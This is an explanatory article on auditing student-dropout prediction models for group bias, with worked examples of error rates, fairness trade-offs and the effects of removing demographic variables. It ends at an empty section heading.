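# Bias audits of student-retention prediction in universities, and what removing demographic variables does

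## How universities predict student dropout and what a bias audit measures

Student-retention prediction uses statistical models to estimate which enrolled students will fail a course or leave before finishing their studies. Universities buy or build early-warning systems, which are software that scores each student's risk and shows the scores to staff. The software flags students as "at risk" when their predicted risk passes a set threshold, and advisers use the flags to decide whom to contact first.

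A bias audit compares a dropout-prediction model's errors across groups of students, usually defined by race, gender, income or age. Every model flags some students who would have succeeded anyway and misses others who go on to leave. When it makes more of these mistakes for one group, the university may be sending help to the wrong people or telling capable students that it expects them to fail. A common proposal is to delete race, sex and similar variables from the model. This may remove the inequality, hide it or make it worse, depending partly on which mistakes the auditor counts.

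### From past records to an adviser's list

Colleges build prediction scores from the records of students whose outcomes they already know. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an early-warning system from the records of a public college in Ontario. They started with 875,697 student-semester records from 2008 to 2023, kept only first-semester students and the information available at intake, and ended with 168,550 records. In *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, Bird, Castleman and Song (2023) modeled course completion at Virginia's community colleges using more than five million records, each describing one student in one course.

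Someone then has to decide what the model should predict, such as failing to return after a year, failing a course, or not graduating within a fixed period. Each choice produces a different list of students. The Ontario college counts students as successful only if they complete the programme within the time allowed. Withdrawal, academic failure and transfer to another institution all count as unsuccessful, so the data do not distinguish a student who moves to a university from one who ran out of money. The Virginia course model counts an A, B or C as a success and groups a D with an F or a withdrawal. A D earns credit there, but some programmes do not accept it and other colleges typically refuse to transfer it.

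An audit uses whatever definition the college chose, and its results also reflect the help that students received in the past. The Ontario college had run support programmes for years, but McConvey and colleagues had no record of who took part. If an adviser persuaded a student to stay, the data show a success, so a model that correctly identified the student as at risk will appear to have made a mistake.

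The model estimates risk from facts about the student and the course, called predictors. The Ontario system used 46, including the programme, high-school grades, English test scores, citizenship, first language, part of the postal code, age, gender, source of funding and whether the student was the first in the family to attend college. Bird and colleagues constructed 287, including the student's grades in the prerequisites for the course in question and characteristics of the instructor. *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction*, published in 2024, mentions other systems that use data on students' daily activity, such as use of the learning-management system (the website that carries course materials and assignments), e-book logs and Wi-Fi connections.

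The predictors must include only information the college has when it makes the prediction. Final grades would make a model of first-week risk look very accurate in testing, but it would fail in use because first-week students have no final grades. Statisticians call the use of such later information leakage. Predictions become more accurate as a semester goes on, but intervention becomes less effective, as *Contrasting Prediction Methods for Early Warning Systems at Undergraduate Level* (2016) points out. The system in *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) scores students a year and a half after enrolment, in a population where students who drop out typically do so after about 2.8 years. The Ontario model scores students on arrival, before they have any college grades.

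During training, software finds the combination of predictors that best reproduces the known outcomes. Bird and colleagues used logistic regression, which adds up weighted predictors and converts the total into a probability. McConvey and colleagues used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The choice of method has little effect on overall accuracy, but it can change which students appear on the list. Bird, Castleman, Song and Zachary Mabel (Education Next, 2021) compared six methods on data from 331,254 Virginia students and found them close in accuracy. However, only 60% of the students whom a simple linear regression placed at high risk were also at high risk according to XGBoost.

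The analysts then test the model on records they did not use to train it. McConvey and colleagues split their records at random, using half for training, a quarter for adjusting the probabilities and a quarter for the final test. Bird and colleagues trained the course model on terms from spring 2014 to autumn 2018 and tested it on data from 2019. Splitting by date is closer to real use, because a college applies its model to students who arrive after the training data end.

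The model produces a probability for each student, and flagging students requires a cut-off. Bird and colleagues set theirs at the average success rate in the training data. This was 75.4% for courses, so a student with a 70% predicted chance of passing counted as a predicted failure. The same rule gave a cut-off of 34% in their model of degree completion, because far fewer students finish a degree than pass a given course. Colleges can also base the cut-off on how many students their advisers can see. The cut-offs in the Ontario study flagged roughly 8% to 25% of students, depending on the group, which McConvey and colleagues judged to be about what advising staff could handle.

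The flags then go to advisers or to the students themselves. McConvey and colleagues describe a composite adviser, based on earlier fieldwork at the college, who opens a dashboard in the first weeks of autumn, finds forty names and spends the next month arranging meetings, tutoring and financial counselling. Georgia State University works on a larger scale, with a system that monitors hundreds of risk indicators and produces tens of thousands of alerts a year, which prompt advisers to call, email or text, according to Insight Into Academia's *The Power of Prediction*. Purdue University's Course Signals, one of the best-known early systems, showed students their own predictions as a traffic light. Resources also run short at this stage. Flaherty (2026) reported in *The Priority?*, from a survey of the administrators responsible for student success, that many institutions struggle to use the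 student data they hold and to find money and staff for new approaches.

### How common the systems are, and how they differ from enrolment models

In spring 2026, 54% of US campus technology chiefs said their institution used predictive analytics to identify at-risk students early, and 17% said it used none for student success (Flaherty and Custer, 2026, *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers*). These figures are rough because only 130 of the 2,379 people invited responded, which gives a margin of error of eight percentage points even if respondents resemble nonrespondents. A larger share, 72%, reported early-alert tools, but some of these may not involve forecasts, since an instructor's report of a poor midterm grade can also trigger an alert.

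Older estimates of adoption vary widely because they count different things. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, cite a 2018 survey of nearly 1,000 institutions in which 89% had made some investment in predictive analytics. Bird and colleagues cite an estimate of nearly 40% for a narrower use, identifying students at risk of dropping out. A reasonable current estimate for the United States is about half of institutions.

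Flaherty and Custer's survey also listed "enrollment and retention predictions" as a single answer, which 55% chose. The two kinds of model use similar data but score different people. A retention model scores enrolled students, and an adviser calls those with bad scores. An enrolment model scores applicants, usually for how likely they are to accept an offer. Brookings' *Enrollment algorithms are contributing to the crises of higher education* describes a two-step process. A model first predicts each admitted applicant's chance of enrolling at a given price, and the college then searches for the distribution of scholarships that best meets its targets for student numbers or tuition income. At least 700 institutions use such algorithms.

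In recruitment and admissions, applicants tend to benefit from a high score, so the harmful mistake is a prediction that is too low. Recruiters can concentrate on applicants who look likely to enrol, and a college that used predicted academic success in admissions would give places to those with high scores. Scholarships are more complicated because the money goes to applicants whose decision it is expected to change. An applicant who seems certain to enrol at full price may be offered less. One university study that Brookings describes raised the share of out-of-state applicants who enrolled from 12.1% to 14.8% while paying out less aid. Findings about bias in enrolment models therefore do not carry over directly to early-warning systems, where a low score leads to support.

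### What an audit counts

To audit a retention model, an auditor starts by making a two-by-two table for each group of students. The rows separate students the model flagged from those it did not, and the columns separate students who left from those who stayed. The auditor then compares the groups' tables.

In an invented example, groups A and B have 1,000 students each, and 200 students in group A and 400 in group B leave university.

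| | Left | Stayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, flagged | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Group A, not flagged | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Group B, flagged | 288 | 192 | 480 |
| Group B, not flagged | 112 | 408 | 520 |

Most audit measures are one of these numbers divided by a total. Here, a flag is the "positive" result, just as a positive medical test indicates disease. Many papers on student success instead call predicted success positive, which swaps the names of the two types of error. The last column of the next table gives the equivalent terms under that convention.

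| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B | Name where "positive" means predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | leavers ÷ all students | 20% | 40% | 1 − success rate |
| Flag rate | flagged ÷ all students | 20% | 48% | 1 − positive rate |
| False alarm rate | flagged stayers ÷ all stayers | 10% | 32% | false negative rate |
| Miss rate | unflagged leavers ÷ all leavers | 40% | 28% | false positive rate |
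| Precision | flagged leavers ÷ all flagged | 60% | 60% | negative predictive value |
| Leaving rate among the unflagged | unflagged leavers ÷ all unflagged | 10% | 21.5% | 1 − precision |

An adviser who looks only at the list of flagged students would see nothing wrong, because 60% of those flagged in each group leave. But the model wrongly flags 32% of the group B students who will stay, compared with 10% in group A. Among students who will leave, group A is at a disadvantage, because the model misses 40% of them, compared with 28% in group B.

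Researchers have named several kinds of equality between groups. Statistical parity requires equal flag rates, regardless of how many students in each group later leave. In the example, the flag rates differ by 28 percentage points. To equalize them with the same 680 flags, the college would have to flag 340 students in each group, although group B contains twice as many leavers. Equalized odds requires equal false alarm rates and equal miss rates, and the example model meets neither requirement. It does meet a third standard, equal precision. When dropout rates differ between groups, it is mathematically impossible for an imperfect model to meet all three standards at once.

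The reversed convention can mislead readers because it changes what some metrics measure. Gándara and colleagues treat success as positive, so "equal opportunity" in their paper means that the model wrongly predicts failure for the same share of eventual graduates in every group. In a paper that treats the flag as positive, the same term would mean that the model fails to flag the same share of eventual dropouts in every group. Precision also depends on the convention. In the example, it is equal across groups when the flag is positive, but it is 90% for group A and 78% for group B when predicted success is positive. Statistical parity and equalized odds give the same result under either convention.

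Two further measures use the scores, not just the flags. As a test of fairness, calibration requires that students with the same score leave at the same rate, whatever their group. This is stricter than equal precision, which lumps together everyone above the threshold. If the system in the example produced only two scores, "flagged" and "not flagged", the "flagged" score would be calibrated across the groups, because 60% of flagged students leave in each. The "not flagged" score would not be, because an unflagged student in group B is about twice as likely to leave as one in group A. Engineers also use "calibration" more loosely, for scores that match actual rates in the student body as a whole. Such scores can still overstate the risk of one group and understate the risk of another.

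The AUC, which some papers call the c-statistic, is the chance that a randomly chosen leaver has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen stayer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The six Virginia methods in Education Next scored between 0.88 and 0.90, and the Ontario model reached 0.86 using only intake data. An auditor can compute the AUC separately for each group to see whether the model ranks students less accurately in one of them, which Bird and colleagues call accuracy bias. But this comparison doesn't detect a uniform shift in one group's scores. If a model added ten points of risk to every student in group B, the group's ranking and AUC would stay the same, but many more of its members would cross the threshold.

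Real data can show a pattern much like the one in the invented table. In the Ontario study, after McConvey and colleagues adjusted the probabilities, the false alarm rate was 7.9% for domestic students and 1.9% for international students, and the miss rates were 43.8% and 56.3%. These figures count a flag as a positive prediction, which reverses the paper's convention. The published rates imply a precision of about 79% for domestic students and 81% for international students, so a college that checked only whether its flags were equally reliable for both groups would have found almost no difference.

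The choice of measure can even reverse an audit's conclusion about a group. Studies that compare false alarm rates have mostly concluded that models are too pessimistic about Black students. Bird and colleagues instead compared Black and White students with the same score. In the lower part of the score range, Black students succeeded less often than White students, so the models had understated their risk. They add that their models would have looked too pessimistic about Black students under the earlier studies' measure. Both results can hold at once, as in group B, where students who stay face three times as many false alarms as those in group A, but unflagged students still leave at twice the rate.

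Error rates are less reliable for small groups. The Ontario test data included 42 students whose gender the college recorded as neither male nor female or did not record at all. The published rates imply that 18 of them succeeded, so one more wrongly flagged student would raise the group's false alarm rate by more than five percentage points. A gap of that size would deserve attention between two large groups, but here it could be due to chance.

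### When a flag helps and when it harms

These measures alone cannot show which group the system treats worse, because that depends on how being flagged affects a student. Gándara and colleagues distinguish statistical unfairness, a difference in rates, from practical unfairness, which arises from how people use the predictions. A model that predicts lower success for racial minorities is unfair by the standard of statistical parity, but the result may be defensible if the university responds by giving those students more financial aid.

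Suppose first that a flag brings useful help, such as tutoring or an emergency grant. The system then fails the leavers it misses, so group A is worse off in the example because 40% of its leavers are missed. International students would likewise be at a disadvantage in the Ontario figures. McConvey and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional student in his first semester who is struggling with coursework in his third language. The model scores him as likely to succeed because past international students completed at high rates. He is not flagged, and the adviser learns of him only when he does not register for the next term.

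If a flag is a burden, the harm lies in false alarms, and group B, at 32%, has the stronger complaint. The same authors imagine a nineteen-year-old, the first in her family to attend college, who is managing well. The model flags her largely because of her postal code, funding source and family's education, and she takes the contact as a judgment that she does not belong. The Education Next article raises the same worry, since a sense of belonging helps students persist.

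The harm a wrong prediction does also depends on how the university uses the score. Gándara and Anahideh (2025) note in *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* that a prediction of failure could deny someone a place if used in admissions, and could steer students of colour away from advanced work if used to recommend courses or majors. In support outreach, a wrong prediction of failure sends resources to students who do not need them while others at greater risk go without. A university can use one score for several of these purposes. For example, an adviser might use it to offer a student tutoring and, in the same meeting, to suggest an easier major.

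When advisers are scarce, each false alarm can take up an appointment that a student in real difficulty might have used. How much this matters depends on whether the appointments help, which an audit of predictions cannot show. A defensible audit would therefore state what the college does with a flag and report the rates of false alarms and missed dropouts for every group, since a single fairness score does not show whether the model flags a group too often or too rarely.

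### The idea of leaving demographic variables out

People who propose deleting demographic variables reason that a model that never receives a student's race cannot treat that student differently because of it. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts discrimination. Studies of student success often add income and first-generation status (neither parent completed college), although the law may not protect these in the same way. A model trained without such attributes is called attribute-blind, and one trained with them is called attribute-aware.

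Removing demographic variables has some justification. Education Next points out that a model using race could give a Black student a lower predicted chance of graduating than a White student with an identical academic record. Some public systems also face legal obstacles or political opposition to using certain characteristics at all. American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means using group membership itself to treat people differently, from disparate impact, which means an unequal effect on groups from a rule that does not mention them. Deleting race from the predictors directly addresses disparate treatment but does not ensure that the model avoids disparate impact. What the law requires of a university is a separate matter.

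Removing a demographic variable leaves some of its information in other predictors. A proxy variable reveals something about a protected attribute, alone or in combination with other variables. McConvey and colleagues name postal code, first language and source of funding as examples. Some proxies also predict the outcome well. In the Virginia data, Black students had a grade point average of 2.13, compared with 2.63 for other students, and grades are among the strongest predictors of graduation. A model without race will therefore still rate Black students, on average, as less likely to finish. Removing grades as well would make the predictions much less useful.

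A university can remove a demographic variable from its model but keep it in its records for audits. Bird and colleagues left race out of their base models and could still audit them because the colleges held each student's race in a separate column. Without that column, nobody could fill in the two tables needed to compare errors. The Ontario college knew first-generation status for only 47% of its students. The model used that status as a predictor, but McConvey and colleagues could not use it to compare error rates, so any disparity between first-generation students and others remains unmeasured.

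## What the mathematics says about removing a demographic variable

Computer scientists call the idea behind removing demographic variables "fairness under unawareness". *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the criterion that a model is fair if it does not explicitly use protected attributes. The criterion concerns only a model's inputs, whereas an audit measures its errors. Algebra and examples with hypothetical student bodies show how removing a variable changes those errors and when it has no effect on them.

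### How the remaining predictors change

Suppose that a student's risk of leaving depends on one predictor, X, and on group membership, G, which is 1 for students in group B and 0 for students in group A:

risk = a + b·X + c·G

Here b is the difference in risk that goes with one unit of X among students of the same group, and c is the difference between the groups among students with the same X. If an analyst deletes G, the regression has to fit the outcomes with X alone. But X usually carries some information about G, which a second equation describes:

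G = d₀ + d·X + remainder

The slope d is the covariance of X and G divided by the variance of X, and the remainder is uncorrelated with X. Putting the second equation into the first gives:

risk = (a + c·d₀) + (b + c·d)·X + c·remainder

Without G, then, the regression gives X a coefficient of b + c·d instead of b. Statisticians call the extra term, c·d, omitted-variable bias. It is the group effect multiplied by the association between X and group. ("Bias" here means a distorted coefficient, which may or may not be unfair to anyone.)

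If c is zero, group membership adds nothing once X is known, so deleting it changes nothing. If d is zero, the coefficient on X stays correct, but the model gives the same prediction to students with the same X in both groups, even when their risks differ. In every other case, the coefficient on X picks up part of the group effect. The formula is exact only for linear regression. Logistic regression and decision trees follow more complicated rules, but a predictor that correlates with the missing variable can still pick up some of its effect.

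### Three invented cases

In each case below, group A has 800 students with high grades and 200 with low grades, and group B has 500 of each. Group B therefore makes up 38% of the high-grade students and 71% of the low-grade students. If X is 1 for low grades and 0 for high, d is the difference between those shares, or 0.33.

**Case 1: group adds no information beyond grades.** In both groups, 10% of students with high grades leave and 50% of students with low grades leave. The group effect c is zero, so the attribute-blind and attribute-aware models make identical predictions, and both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose the university flags everyone with low grades. It wrongly flags 100 of the 820 students in group A who would stay, a false alarm rate of 12%, and 250 of the 700 in group B, a rate of 36%. It misses 44% of the students who leave in group A and 17% in group B. Deleting the group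 variable cannot narrow these gaps because the model did not use it. The gaps arise because group B has more students with low grades, and half the students with low grades stay.

**Case 2: group B has a higher risk at the same grades.** Group A's risks remain 10% and 50%, but group B's are now 20% and 60%. An aware model predicts all four correctly. A blind model can only predict the average for each level of grades, which is 13.8% for high and 57.1% for low. It understates the risk of every student in group B and overstates the risk of every student in group A. Its two predictions differ by 43.3 percentage points, although low grades add only 40 points within either group. The other 3.3 points are the omitted-variable bias, 10 × 0.33.

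Bird and colleagues' base models for Virginia, which left out race, understated the risk of Black students with low scores in the same way. If students in group B instead persisted at higher rates than their grades suggest, c would be negative and the blind model would overstate their risk.

**Case 3** has the same risks as case 2, but the university also records a postcode, which matches the student's group for 90% of students at each level of grades. Postcode has no effect of its own on leaving. A flexible blind model, such as one built from decision trees, still predicts that 18.5% of high-grade students in group B's postcodes will leave, compared with 10.6% in group A's. This 7.9-point difference recovers most of the 10-point effect of the deleted group variable.

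The next table gives the average prediction for each kind of student.

| | Actual risk | Blind model, grades only | Blind model, grades and postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, high grades | 10% | 13.8% | 11.4% |
| Group A, low grades | 50% | 57.1% | 52.9% |
| Group B, high grades | 20% | 13.8% | 17.7% |
| Group B, low grades | 60% | 57.1% | 58.8% |

The postcode makes the averages more accurate, but it concentrates the remaining error on students who live where their group is rare. The 80 high-grade students in group A who have a group B postcode get a prediction of 18.5%, nearly double their real risk. The 50 high-grade students in group B who have a group A postcode get 10.6%, about half their real risk. An aware model would make neither mistake. Researchers have separately measured how well actual student records reveal group membership.

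### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

The unequal false alarms in case 1 follow from a constraint that applies to any system of flags. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, stated it as an identity, which in the terms used here reads:

false alarm rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

The identity comes from counting students. The base rate multiplied by (1 − miss rate) gives the share of the group who were flagged and left. Multiplying that by (1 − precision) ÷ precision gives the share who were flagged and stayed, and dividing the result by the share of the group who stayed gives the false alarm rate. Group B in case 1 has a base rate of 30%, precision of 50% and a miss rate of 17%, so its false alarm rate is (0.30 ÷ 0.70) × 1 × 0.83, or 36%.

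If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate, only the first term, the odds of leaving, can differ. The group with higher odds must have a higher false alarm rate, unless flags are never wrong and neither group has false alarms. If the base rates are equal, the false alarm rates are too. A university can equalize both error rates if it accepts unequal precision. With the base rates of case 1, a false alarm rate of 20% and a miss rate of 40% in both groups would mean that 56% of flagged students in group B leave but only 40% of those in group A. Advisers would then have reason to take a flag on a student in group A less seriously.

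Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Among 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. At cut-offs of four or higher on the ten-point scale, the score was about equally precise for both groups, but its false alarm and miss rates differed. Given those base rates, if precision and miss rates were equal, the false alarm rate would have to be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The same constraint applies to the Ontario model, whose flags are about equally precise for domestic and international students. The published rates imply that roughly 35% of domestic students and 16% of international students did not complete on time, so some gap in error rates was unavoidable.

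In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem about scores before a cut-off is applied. It concerns three requirements: scores are calibrated within each group, the average score of students who stay is the same in both groups, and the average score of students who leave is also the same in both groups. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

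Let x be the average score of stayers in a group, y the average score of leavers, and p the group's base rate, the share who leave. If the scores are calibrated, their average across the group equals p, so (1 − p)·x + p·y = p, which gives x = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups but p is not, the equation can hold for both only when x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. In case 1, where the scores are calibrated, stayers average 14.9% in group A and 24.3% in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can approximately meet the three requirements only if prediction is close to perfect or the groups' base rates are close to equal.

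Their theorem still applies after a demographic variable is deleted, because its scoring rule uses only each person's other characteristics. The result holds whatever method produces the scores. Deleting a variable can change which requirement a model fails and by how much, but the model will still fail at least one as long as students in one group leave more often and the predictions are imperfect. No audited retention model is close to perfect, so in practice a university has to decide which inequality it is more willing to accept.

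### The case for keeping race in the model

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) that blinding a model to race can harm the people it is meant to protect. They separate estimating each person's outcome from deciding how to use the estimates. They argue that a college that cares about academic performance and racial diversity should estimate performance as accurately as it can, including race as a predictor if that improves accuracy. It can then pursue diversity by setting different thresholds for different groups.

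Suppose the college has settled how many Black and how many White applicants to admit. It gets the strongest class by ranking each group separately and admitting from the top of each list. A less accurate predictor can only put weaker applicants at the top. This is true for every split, so a stronger preference for diversity can justify changing the split but never choosing a less accurate predictor.

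Their data came from a nationally representative survey that followed American eighth-graders from 1988 into their mid-twenties. They took 4,274 White and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college and used school records to predict who would have a college grade point average below 2.75. They then simulated admissions while holding the share of admitted students below that mark at 14%. The admitted class was 7% Black with a race-blind model and 19% Black with a race-aware model. A third method, which first adjusted the school measures so that Black and White students had the same averages, produced a class that was 11% Black.

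The aware model did better because school measures such as test scores had a different relationship to college grades for Black and White students. The blind model had to apply one relationship to everyone, and it placed some Black students in the second-riskiest tenth whom the aware model placed in the safest tenth. In Case 2, which has no such difference in relationships, the blind model gets the levels wrong but ranks students correctly within each group, so a university with separate thresholds would lose nothing by using it. The size of the benefit therefore depends on how much group membership changes the order of students within a group, and 469 Black students are a fairly small sample for estimating that.

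The argument also assumes that the university may use separate thresholds. Without them, an aware model can produce lopsided results. Suppose that in case 2 the advisers have 500 appointments and contact the students with the highest scores. Under the aware model, all 500 appointments go to low-grade students in group B, 300 of whom would leave, and none go to group A. The blind model gives all 700 students with low grades the same score. If the university chooses 500 of them at random, about 357 will come from group B and 143 from group A, and about 286 of the 500 would leave.

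| 500 appointments in case 2 | Aware model | Blind model |
|---|---|---|
| Leavers contacted | 300 | 286 |
| False alarm rate, group A / group B | 0% / 33% | 9% / 24% |
| Miss rate, group A / group B | 100% / 25% | 60% / 46% |

Here, deleting the variable makes the predictions worse and the error rates more equal. An audit that reported only one of these effects would mislead. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues would argue that the university could have kept the aware model and reserved 143 appointments for group A, with the same result as the blind model. Rambachan, Kleinberg and Mullainathan later argued more generally that a preference for equity should change how information is used in a decision, but is not by itself a reason to change how analysts extract information from data.

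A more serious difficulty is that the recorded outcome may not be the one the university cares about. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that an additional predictor can then make predictions of the true outcome worse. In the simplest version of the result, analysts should leave out a variable if, among people alike on the other predictors, it is positively correlated with the recorded outcome and negatively correlated with the true one, or the reverse. The paper's main example is arrest as a measure of crime. Living in a heavily policed area raises the chance of arrest, but if two people have the same arrest record, the one from the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences.

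Student records can have the same defect. The Ontario college counts transfers as unsuccessful. Imagine that in case 2, students in group B transfer to a university more often, and that transfers account for 12 points of their recorded risk at each level of grades. Their real risk of dropping out is then 8% with high grades and 48% with low, slightly below group A's. The aware model still predicts 20% and 60% for them, while the blind model predicts 13.8% and 57.1%, which is closer to the truth. The blind model is worse for group A, but its average squared error over all 2,000 students is lower. So with the same recorded data, either model can be more accurate, depending on what happened to the students who left. If the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by independent random error, more information still helps in general, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also proved. But analysts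 can rarely observe the true outcome, so they often have to assume which situation they are in.

### Estimating with the attribute and then averaging it out

Universities have an option besides deleting the variable or using it in full. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes a method for settings where law or policy prohibits the use of some characteristics and correlated predictors, such as postcodes and credit scores, are contentious. The analyst first estimates the model with the protected attribute included, so that the other predictors do not absorb its effect. When making predictions, the analyst replaces each person's value for that attribute with the population average.

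In the first step of case 3, low grades add 40 points, membership of group B adds 10, and the postcode adds nothing. Half of the students belong to group B, so the second step adds half of the group effect, 5 points, to everyone's prediction. Every student with high grades then gets a prediction of 15% and every student with low grades gets 55%, wherever they live. The postcode no longer acts as a substitute for group membership, and low grades count for as much as they do within each group. If the postcode had also affected risk directly, for example through a long commute, the model would have kept that effect. This is the advantage over banning postcodes outright. Pope and Sydnor illustrated it with data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, part of American unemployment insurance.

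The method does not make the scores accurate for each group. In case 3 it overstates group A's risk by 5 points and understates group B's by the same amount, because it is designed to remove the group difference. If flagged students receive help, group B may get less of it as a result. The method also does not equalize error rates. In case 1 there is no group effect to average out, so the false alarm rates stay at 12% and 36%.

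In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) examine this problem in pretrial detention. They distinguish the direct effect of using race as a predictor from the proxy effects of using predictors correlated with race. They argue that removing every correlated predictor is unlikely to work, because nearly all predictors correlate with race. Instead, they propose two statistical corrections that use race during estimation but not to treat individuals differently. In New York City data, both substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained compared with commonly used algorithms. Fewer high scores for Black defendants counted as a gain because detention is a burden, but in an early-warning system the same correction could mean fewer offers of tutoring for Black students. Both corrections also require the institution to collect data on race and give it to the analysts,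 which a rule against any use of demographic data would prevent.

### Erasing demographic information altogether

Many models convert their inputs into an internal set of features, called a representation, before making a prediction. Some engineers try to train the representation to have the same distribution in every group, so that nobody can recover group membership from it. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* that this can create new bias.

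If the representation has the same distribution in both groups, so do the scores, and a common threshold flags the same share of each group, which is statistical parity. When base rates differ, the shares of wrong predictions in the two groups must then add up to at least the difference between the base rates. In case 2 the base rates are 18% and 40%, so the two shares must total at least 22 percentage points, and all the errors may be in one group. When base rates differ, complete erasure also rules out equalized odds unless the scores are useless for predicting the outcome.

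The researchers tested this on five standard datasets, covering subjects such as income, credit and crime, and on two tasks with chest X-rays. In the main comparison, they widened the difference in base rates by removing half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer of them. On the Dutch dataset, erasure cut the AUC for recovering group membership from 0.77 to 0.52, close to guessing, and the gap in positive prediction rates fell from 0.30 to 0.01. But the equalized-odds gap, which measures differences in error rates, rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and the AUC for the prediction task fell from 0.90 to 0.71.

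Erasure widened the equalized-odds gap in four of the five standard datasets but narrowed it in the COMPAS data and in both X-ray tasks. The narrowing is consistent with the mathematics, which implies that error rates will be unequal after complete erasure but does not determine whether they were more unequal before. None of the data concerned students, and the researchers had enlarged the differences in base rates, so the size of the harm in a retention model is unknown.

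Parikh and colleagues found a milder version less damaging. It makes the representation the same across groups only among people with the same outcome, so leavers in one group resemble leavers in the other. On the Dutch data, this reduced the equalized-odds gap to 0.03 and kept the AUC at 0.89. But the difference in precision between groups grew from 0.27 to 0.34, as expected given that equal error rates conflict with equal precision.

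In Case 1, flagging the same number of students in each group would bring the groups' error rates much closer together but catch fewer leavers. The original rule flagged all 700 students with low grades and caught 350 leavers. To flag 350 students in each group, the university would have to flag all 200 low-grade students in group A along with 150 who have high grades, and pass over 150 low-grade students in group B. The false alarm rates in groups A and B would move from 12% and 36% to 29% and 25%, and the miss rates from 44% and 17% to 36% and 42%. The same total number of flags would catch only 290 leavers. The university would also have to know each student's group to apply the rule, and would treat students with identical grades differently because of their group.

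## Retrospective audits of error rates by group, and attempts to correct them

When groups leave at different rates, some inequality in the errors is unavoidable. Researchers cannot work out from algebra alone how large it will be or which students it will affect, so they measure it with retrospective audits. They train a model on some past students whose outcomes are known, use it to predict the outcomes of the others, and compare the errors by group. Many repeat this with different random splits so that the result depends less on which students are in the test set. *Auditing the Imputation Effect on Fairness of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education*, a 2021 study, used a stricter test called prospective evaluation, which checks a model trained on historical data against new data. In either design, no adviser acts on the predictions, so the audit cannot measure the consequences of the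 errors.

### A national cohort of American students

Gándara and colleagues audited predictions for students who attended a four-year institution, using data from the Education Longitudinal Study of 2002, a nationally representative American survey that followed people who were in tenth grade that year. The models predicted whether each student would hold at least a bachelor's degree eight years after they were due to finish high school. The 27 predictors covered demographic and socioeconomic traits, grades, preparation for college, and characteristics of the high school, such as size, region, and the share of pupils on free or reduced-price lunch.

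They trained four types of model: decision trees, which sort students through a series of yes-or-no questions; random forests, which combine many such trees; logistic regression; and support vector machines, which look for the boundary that best separates the two outcomes. Each model learned from 80% of the students and predicted outcomes for the other 20%, over 30 random splits that kept the mix of races and outcomes the same in both parts. Accuracy averaged 77% and did not differ significantly between the four types. That is a modest result, since predicting that every student would earn a degree would have been right roughly 70% of the time.

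The next table shows the random forest's results, with a prediction of "no degree" treated as a flag.

| | Earned no degree | Flagged | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 28% | 16% | 12% | 65% |
| Asian | 27% | 11% | 6% | 73% |
| Black | 44% | 40% | 19% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 37% | 39% | 21% | 28% |

Among students who earned a degree, the model in Gándara and colleagues' study wrongly predicted failure for 21% of Hispanic students and 19% of Black students, but only 12% of White students. Combined with the share of each group that graduated, the published rates imply that the model was right about roughly three-quarters of the students in each of the four groups. The study's conclusion that the models are less accurate for Black and Hispanic students is therefore true of false predictions of failure, but not of overall accuracy.

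Miss rates, by contrast, were higher for White and Asian students. The model failed to flag 65% of the White students and 73% of the Asian students who never earned a degree, compared with 33% of Black and 28% of Hispanic students. Gándara and colleagues count this too as bias against Black and Hispanic students, because the model more often wrongly predicted success for White and Asian students. That interpretation suits admissions, but in an early-warning system the same error means that nobody contacts a student who is going to fail.

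If a flag brings useful help, misses matter more than false alarms. The gap between White and Hispanic students was also much larger for misses, at 37 percentage points compared with 9 for false alarms, and this model would have served struggling White and Asian students worst. Gándara and colleagues accept that a biased model could direct more support to disadvantaged students, but they warn staff against treating those students as less likely to succeed. If flags mainly discourage students, Black and Hispanic students would be harmed more.

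Part of the pattern comes from the cut-off. Models of this kind normally predict whichever outcome is more likely, so they flag only students whose estimated risk is above 50%. In a group where 28% leave, many of those who leave have estimated risks of 30% or 40% and get no flag. In the table, 28% of White students earned no degree, but the model flagged only 16%. A university could identify more of the White students who will leave by lowering the cut-off for that group. But the published rates imply that only about half of the flagged White students earned no degree, compared with about three-quarters of the flagged Black students, and a lower cut-off would make flags on White students even less reliable.

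Unequal base rates do not fully explain the differences between groups in the table. Hispanic students left without a degree less often than Black students, yet they had slightly more false alarms, and they are the only group for which the model predicted failure more often than it occurred. Gándara and Anahideh suggest reasons why predictions might be wrong for both groups. College entrance exams predict performance less accurately for Black and Hispanic students than for White and Asian students. Models also leave out influences such as campus climate and family support, often because nobody collects the data.

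### Four corrections before or during training

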